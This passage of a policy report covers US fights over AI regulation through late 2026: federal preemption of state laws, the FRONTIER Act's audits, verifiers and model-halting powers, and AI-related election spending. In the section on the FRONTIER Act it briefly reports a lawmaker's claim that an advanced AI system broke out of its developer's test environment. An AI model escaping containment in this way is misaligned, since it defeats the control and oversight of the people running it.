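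Two of its instructions could affect the safety groups' laws in particular, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure requirements. Commerce must look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

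Lawyers doubted that the agencies had the power to do much of this. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) found little legal basis for broad preemption and advised companies to keep obeying state law. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argued that the FCC regulates communications providers, not AI developers. It also pointed out that Cruz had tried to impose the broadband condition by legislation, which suggests that the Commerce Department lacked the authority to impose it alone.

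Pressure on states can still work without a court victory. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's discrimination law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports this sequence but doesn't establish that the lawsuits caused the change. A letter and private calls from the White House probably helped stop Fiefia's bill in Utah.

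The March framework was better designed to divide the opposition. It would let states keep general consumer and fraud laws, child protections, zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). But states could not regulate AI development, which the California, New York and Illinois laws do. Neil Chilson, who had called the Center for AI Policy's licensing bill authoritarian, told AP that the framework looked like an attempt "to build a larger tent" (*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

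The FTC's proposal is a smaller threat to the safety groups. The executive order had called on the agency to explain when a state law that requires a model to alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices, so the proposal targets laws like Colorado's. SB 53 doesn't dictate what models must say, so the FTC's reasoning fits it poorly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt any state law.

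### The argument for one national rule

The best case for preemption is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. This is true however many laws the states pass. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders". The White House also argues that AI development affects foreign policy and national security, which are federal responsibilities.

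State laws can also conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. He argued that such inconsistencies hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

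CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

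Most of those laws don't regulate AI companies. *The Patchwork Myth*, a Commonplace article making a conservative case for state laws, cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 governed how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the rest funded research or set up task forces. Fewer still cover frontier safety. Three states have similar laws on it, and a developer can meet the shortest reporting deadline and satisfy all three. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small startup has little to do under any of them.

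This answers only the complaint about cost. The groups answer the complaint about California governing the country by saying that Congress can set a national standard whenever it likes, as long as the standard is strong. During the defense bill fight, the California Attorney General asked that any federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. But a floor wouldn't give companies the uniformity they want, because any state could still pass stricter rules.

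A single federal standard has clear advantages if Congress can pass good rules and keep them current. Fiefia and Butler both told the December 2026 panel that they didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Fiefia said that even a three-year freeze on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI".

Matsui (2025), in a letter to congressional leaders, cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security. This result doesn't establish whether the public opposes preemption, because people who want such rules may still prefer that the federal government write them.

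### Why opposition held together

Allies can oppose the same bill for unrelated reasons. A dockworkers' union fought the Blackburn–Cruz deal over automation in ports, and a highway safety group fought it over self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Both wanted the same vote, so neither had to accept the other's reason. Supporters of a bill, by contrast, must agree on its text, and each clause may drive away an ally. Opponents also win if Congress doesn't act, and it usually doesn't act on AI.

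Supporters of preemption had the harder job in 2025. Revanur says industry groups and the White House disagreed about how much to concede and never found an offer that could split her coalition. Encode's regular calls with allies also helped keep the coalition together. But the Cruz deal won over Blackburn for a day, and Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written it without the group's input, so a better-prepared offer might last longer.

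The greatest risk for the safety groups is a preemption deal that satisfies everyone else. In March 2026 Blackburn put forward a draft bill that would preempt state laws on managing catastrophic risk from frontier AI, which are the laws the safety groups had won. In November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Even Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah, told the panel that catastrophic risks that cross state lines belong with the federal government. Parents, musicians and governors could accept that division without losing much, but ARI and Encode would give up their state laws and would need a strong federal law in return.

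## What became of the federal frontier AI bills?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills that safety groups backed. The most detailed of them, the FRONTIER Act, was still in committee, and its Republican author had not accepted his Democratic partner's plan to let stricter state laws stand. The annual defense acts did include a few small AI provisions that furthered the groups' causes.

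### The bills and their backers

| Bill | Sponsors | Core provision | Safety groups in support | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024 and 2026) | Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn | A basis in law for the federal AI testing center | ARI (2024), Alliance for Secure AI (2026) | Taken up by a Senate committee in 2024 |
| AI safety review office (2024) | Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Federal review of extreme risks | Center for AI Policy, with reservations | Introduced |
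| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Senators Hawley, Blumenthal | Compulsory government testing before release | None confirmed | Introduced |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025) | Senator Grassley and colleagues | No retaliation against AI workers who report dangers | None confirmed | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Representatives Lieu, Moran | Means to shut models down, and a power to order it | ARI, ControlAI, AI Policy Network, Alliance for Secure AI | Introduced |
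| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Representatives Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, a power to halt models | Encode, with reservations | Referred to two House committees |

The bill on the testing center would require the least of developers and has drawn the widest support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* reports that technology companies and safety advocates urged Congress to pass the 2024 version, and that two more senators, one from each party, had cosponsored it. That Congress ended without passing it. The Trump administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the four sponsors reintroduced the bill in February 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed the new version but asked Congress to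 follow it with a law on AI's effects on workers and families, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is far stricter. Biometric Update reported that its Energy Department tests would be compulsory for any developer above a set level of computing power. The bill has a sponsor from each party, which the Center for AI Policy never secured for its own licensing bill, but it has advanced no further.

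### The draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a frontier AI bill, according to LawAI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and on June 4 the two published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check on them every six months. The draft would have frozen state laws about how companies build AI, and both the freeze and the developers' duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the draft would also have written CAISI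 into law and authorized $100 million a year for it.

Trahan met the most resistance from her own party. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its co-chairs, who include Ted Lieu, said the text "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Lieu had been one of the Democrats most likely to work with Obernolte, since the two had led the House's AI task force together. Two software trade associations supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and the digital rights group Public Knowledge attacked the freeze on state laws.

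Sponsors said the freeze would spare state rules on how people use AI, but 203 state legislators expected companies to argue in court that it reached much further. In a June 16 letter to Congress, they warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision", according to Broadband Breakfast. Doug Fiefia, whose own bill had just failed in Utah, was among the signers. Steinhauser told Roll Call (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", a test that a later draft might pass.

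### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan rewrote much of the draft's safety part and introduced it as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. Like the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it sorts their developers by both revenue and spending over the previous three years.

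| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register; send the government summaries of risks from internal use |
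| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough |

Because a company must meet both tests, a startup that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. New York's amended law has the same gap. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

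In other respects the bill is stricter than the state laws. Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety plans, which California leaves to the companies. Developers would have to report theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody got hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no harm, and that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, justified such rules by saying that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

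The federal bill also defines catastrophe more broadly than California does. California's definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill would also count help with building a "cyber weapon", so it would cover an attack by a criminal who used a model to write the software and launched it himself.

The table of contents in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists a section prohibiting retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but H.R. 9925 dropped it. An employee who knew that a company's incident reports were false would have to rely on state law or a separate federal act for protection.

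### From a bad assessment to a shutdown order

Annual auditors would check whether a company followed its plan. The verifiers would have the harder job of deciding whether the plan and the safeguards keep risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when it is mitigated enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

If a verifier finds that a very large developer's safeguards won't stop its new model from helping to make a biological weapon, it sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't ask for a softer version first. The company must tell the verifier within 14 days what it plans to do, and the verifier then has a week to say whether the plan is adequate. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of the original.

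These steps don't require the company to follow the verifier's advice, although Commerce could write rules about when companies must make corrections. The bill also imposes no general duty to keep risk at the acceptable level, so a company could receive a highly critical report, publish it, and still release the model.

If the verifier thought the danger was imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's training, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and in the most urgent cases could do so before the company had a chance to respond. The company could demand a hearing inside the department, but courts could review the order during that period only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding. Each day of violation could bring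 a $10 million penalty, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is a stronger power than ARI asked for, since ARI's August 2026 plan would have required the government to go to a judge after 72 hours. But the bill would also take power away from the president by making this procedure the only way for any federal official to halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had called for legislation after the export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 gave the company no due process. The restriction might not prevent another such order, because an administration could cite another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

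The verifiers are the bill's most original feature and probably its most fragile. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, argues that licensing experts to judge each company's plan keeps the law flexible, whereas detailed technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem, so it would have a reason to be candid. But the company it judges would also choose and pay it, and victims of a disaster could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients. It would never begin if no organization qualified, so ARI wants government examiners to do this work at first.

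### Section 9(b)

The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development in general. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reports. States could still protect children, apply their ordinary consumer and civil rights laws, regulate companies that merely use AI, and set rules for their own agencies.

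Those three areas are central to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Saxena reported that Trahan's office said the June draft would federalize those laws. The narrower clause still covers most of what they require. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because none of the three areas mentions them. The clause on incidents is the widest, since it applies to safety incidents involving any AI model, not just frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports about smaller models that the federal law doesn't cover.

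The bill would restore a role for states in enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and assessment reports, and could then sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

Fiefia criticized the bill on December 1 for a three-year override of state laws, according to Keith. The three-year limit was in the June draft. H.R. 9925's override would cover fewer laws but has no expiry date, so it would last until Congress repealed it.

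### What the groups said about it

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the rewritten bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft and a step in the right direction, but said that important issues remained. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing frontier AI, considered it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but also wanted changes. Both statements come from a release by Trahan's office, republished on the site Capitol Releases. Calvin's reservations are more informative because Trahan had reason to choose favorable reactions.

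ARI was less enthusiastic, objecting that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a risky model when they have a strong incentive to release it. It gave the sponsors credit for including the power to halt a model, but thought Congress and the public should debate who makes the first decision. The bill's text supports ARI's objection, because the company makes that decision and the verifier only advises. A supporter could reply that six-monthly reports, which the government sees immediately, would make a reckless release much harder to defend and give the secretary evidence for an emergency order.

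Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's voluntary verification law, applauded the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification. Its support was predictable because it has spent years promoting that idea. Public Knowledge's change of position is better evidence that the rewrite was substantial. It had opposed the June draft because the override reached too far, and it endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the override, according to another release on Capitol Releases. The industry was less enthusiastic. CCIA, the technology trade group that wants one national rulebook, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill on July 28.

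### Trahan's November outline

Trahan said when she introduced the bill that it would give developers "a single, clear national standard". On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, she abandoned that goal in a published outline. According to Broadband Breakfast, the outline replaced Section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

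The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, which ARI had asked for in August. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a second violation, while the July bill allows $1 million a day. New York's maximum is higher for a violation that lasts one day, but the federal maximum is more than twice as high for one that lasts a week. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Companies would face uncertainty until judges settled the question, which helps explain why Obernolte,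 who wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules, might hesitate.

Trahan's outline had competition. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published their own plan the same day, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced. Other proposals ranged from a company's draft to an outright ban:

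- Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft that would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a near-term catastrophe was foreseeable. It would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed that AI companies worth $1 billion or more obtain a charter from Congress, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).
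- The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Beyer also helped found the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act. More than two dozen members had joined by the start of December. Its leaders want to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. A caucus can't hold a vote on legislation or send it to the floor, but it gives the advocacy groups a list of interested offices, including some Republican ones.

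### Where the bills stopped

Committee jurisdiction was the first obstacle. If the June draft had been filed as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. Splitting it helped the less controversial parts advance. The House Science Committee approved bills covering most of the package in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill on the floor in December, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the referral on July 23.

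Republican leaders controlled the House floor. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already ruled out a moratorium on AI development, and he had little reason to let Democrats set the agenda weeks before an election.

The White House favored voluntary measures. Mollenkamp reported that just before the June draft appeared, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Executive Order 14409 also ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to The Standard. The administration was willing to support a federal law that overrode state rules, but wanted it to place a minimal burden on companies.

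All these problems involved preemption. Republicans and technology companies saw ending separate state laws as the main benefit of a federal law, while ARI, the state legislators and many Democrats saw it as the main drawback. When Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override, they gained Public Knowledge's support and a warmer response from Encode. Trahan then risked losing her Republican partner's support when she replaced the override with a federal minimum that states could exceed. The two sides agree on much of the rest. Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits.

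### What passed inside defense bills

The defense act of December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode claims some credit for the provision, which has no penalty or reporting duty and leaves the military free to use AI elsewhere in its nuclear systems.

Encode's influence on the nuclear provision is hard to establish. The idea already had powerful supporters, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had affirmed human control of nuclear weapons a month earlier. Encode's lobbying report for spring 2025 lists two defense provisions, but both belong to the following year's bill. The report confirms that Encode lobbied on defense legislation but doesn't show whether the lobbying succeeded.

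The act passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that might match human abilities across most tasks. The committee could affect how the military prepares, but neither act imposes any of the FRONTIER Act's duties on commercial developers.

Congress may limit chip exports next. In November, after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings in China, lawmakers from both parties tried to use the new defense bill to limit chip sales there. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the limits, according to Lau and colleagues. ARI has lobbied for such controls since 2025. These limits would slow Chinese developers without regulating American ones, which makes them much easier for Republicans to accept than safety audits.

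### What may change in January 2027

Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor, which removes two of the obstacles that stopped the FRONTIER Act.

Disputes over jurisdiction will still cause trouble. Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House but lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. Democrats also disagree on substance. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona representative, wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban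 on superintelligence to top the agenda from the first day, and Trahan's bill includes neither.

A floor version could pass the House with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate, it would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if no Democrat defected. Trahan doesn't need Obernolte's support to pass a bill in the House, but without it the bill will have trouble attracting enough Republican senators.

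## Did spending on elections help?

Safety advocates gained some useful allies in the congressional elections of November 2026, but it's hard to show that their money decided any race. Public First, the election network that ARI's president, Brad Carson, cofounded, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. The candidate it spent the most on, New York legislator Alex Bores, lost his primary in June.

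### Why the advocates moved into elections

A legislator may agree with a safety group and still fear that supporting its bill will lose them the next election. Leading the Future, a super PAC that technology executives and investors launched in August 2025, gave legislators more reason to worry. It backs candidates from both parties who favor light national rules that override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the PAC would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three now have frontier AI laws.

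Leading the Future's main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Their model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and other politicians learned that opposing the industry might threaten their own seats. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future runs ads on whatever issues sway voters, such as jobs or immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A candidate could therefore lose a seat because of an AI bill, even if the ads never mentioned it.

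Lobbyists can't do much about that fear. The blogger danieleth had predicted in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the AI industry would reach "approximate political dominance" unless something changed. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former U.S. representative from Utah, announced Public First in late 2025. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

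### How Public First is built

The network consists of Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that lobbies and runs campaigns on AI policy, and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. Leading the Future also has a separate arm for each party, which lets a Republican candidate take its help without appearing in the same ads and filings as Democrats.

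By June 2026, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Also in July, Public First Action began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

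Public First's count of $63 million is hard to reconcile with federal records. Adding the $54 million or more that Leading the Future spent would bring the total to at least $117 million. But AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). State races, ads about policy and transfers to other committees may account for the difference. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener.

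### The New York primary

Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, ran in the Democratic primary for a safely Democratic congressional district in Manhattan. He campaigned on independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. Micah Lasher beat him 39 percent to 35 with 87 percent of votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

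Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Its ads attacked his past job at Palantir and the support he had from rival PACs. NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending for him at $15 million, while Transformer counted a little over $13 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC. Two other committees raised the total from pro-safety super PACs to more than $19 million:

- You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million;
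- DREAM NYC, whose backers include AI workers and people with links to effective altruism, spent $2.5 million.

On those figures, Bores's supporters outspent the industry by more than two to one, and he still lost. But total outside spending on the two candidates was nearly even, because former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put at least $10 million behind Lasher. With Leading the Future's money, that made at least $18 million on Lasher's side.

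Lasher had other advantages. Jerry Nadler, who held the seat, and Governor Hochul both endorsed him. He was Nadler's protégé and had been Hochul's policy director. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Lasher a 61 percent chance of winning and Bores 10 percent. The day before the vote, they gave Lasher 68 percent and Bores 31. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May had the two within four points of each other, and some put Bores ahead.

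Bores gained support while the industry was attacking him. The attacks brought him national press coverage, and some observers think they helped him. The money spent on his behalf may also have helped, though much of it came late in the race, and the polls can't separate its effect from that of the attacks.

The campaign against Bores had mixed results as a warning to other politicians. Safety groups lost a candidate who knew the subject unusually well, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

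Leading the Future also lost funding over the race. Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the group's part in it, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The crypto industry's election spending, which the group was copying, also looked less effective by the end of the year. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in November although the industry had spent $64 million to stop him, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

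### The November results

| Network | What it wants | Spending | Congressional candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stronger AI safeguards | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

Two of Leading the Future's races, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi, were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published these totals, so the group's final count could be as high as 43.

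The winners Public First backed included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law. Rutinel won a swing seat after making his work on AI central to his campaign. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, won in North Carolina, and Celeste Maloy, who co-wrote the November outline for an AI safety law, won in Utah. Safety groups can expect these four to take an interest in frontier AI bills, and Wiener has already passed one.

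The industry's largest bet in a competitive general election failed. American Mission (the Republican arm of Leading the Future) and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost in a state that President Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, also opposed industry-backed candidates. Tech workers and unions launched it in June with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). In October its sister organization, Guardrails Action, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

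The alliance spent more than $1 million opposing Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both lost. The national swing to the Democrats may explain Flint's defeat, but it can't explain Gomez's. The alliance had also spent $300,000 supporting the candidate who beat Gomez, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. But a sitting congressman can lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

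### Why the win rates say little

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but this doesn't mean the industry's money worked better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. This strategy, which White calls "back the winners," can inflate a success rate. By her figures, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

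Both AI networks spent most of their money in primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed federal records and independent race ratings a few days before the election. He found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. In a safe district, help in the primary may matter a great deal, but the candidate's win in November is not further evidence that the money worked.

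Foushee's primary is a more useful case. She narrowly beat a progressive challenger in March, and a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help her. The race was close enough that the money could have decided the result, but so could many other factors.

Counting candidates also doesn't show how unevenly Public First spent. Leading the Future accounted for about $27.4 million of the primary money, according to UA.News, which leaves roughly $23 million for Public First. More than half of that went to Bores, but in the count of 17 candidates he counts the same as someone who received a small fraction as much.

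The national mood helped Democrats regardless of who paid for their ads. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though some of the Republicans he backed also lost.

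AI mattered to voters. In exit polls, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But much of the anger was about data centers, electricity bills and jobs, so a Democrat who won by opposing a data center hasn't necessarily committed to voting for audits of frontier models.

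Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governor's race in Florida and publicly supports state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal AI guardrails.

Safety groups need to pass bills, while the industry mainly needs to stop them. The industry can therefore succeed even if some of the legislators it supported vote against it, but elections have to help safety groups much more than they help the industry.

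### Is Anthropic paying for rules it can live with?

Critics say that Public First serves Anthropic, which may be less burdened than its rivals by the rules the network promotes. David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company bends regulation to its own benefit.

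When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it replied that good rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so they wouldn't hold back smaller firms. This answers the complaint about startups but doesn't address large rivals, which might have to change more than Anthropic would.

Anthropic (2026) repeated its call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models when it announced its second gift. But its draft law would require the government to persuade a judge first, so the company can sincerely want stricter rules and still prefer a version that suits it.

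Bores's campaign is some evidence that the network doesn't simply follow Anthropic, its largest known donor. In April he proposed taxing AI use and equity in frontier AI companies to compensate people who lose their jobs. Anthropic would have had to pay, yet Public First spent more on him than on anyone else.

Anthropic also says that neither of its gifts may be used to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that this surprised many people who had assumed the first $20 million would pay for campaign ads. But if Anthropic's money covers staff and ads about AI policy, Public First Action can save other donors' gifts for elections. And because a 501(c)(4) may not make campaigning its main activity, spending a large sum on public education may leave it more legal room to campaign with its other money.

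Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, and several employees contributed too, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The company also has a separate PAC, which gives directly to candidates and takes voluntary donations of up to $5,000 a year from employees.

### Which donors are public

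Amodei's gift is public because it went to a super PAC. Public First Action can keep its donors private, and in April its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of the $80 million raised by June, and the public can't tell who gave most of the rest.

Leading the Future discloses more because it raises much of its money through its main super PAC. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million. But the group also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can run ads on AI policy without naming its donors.

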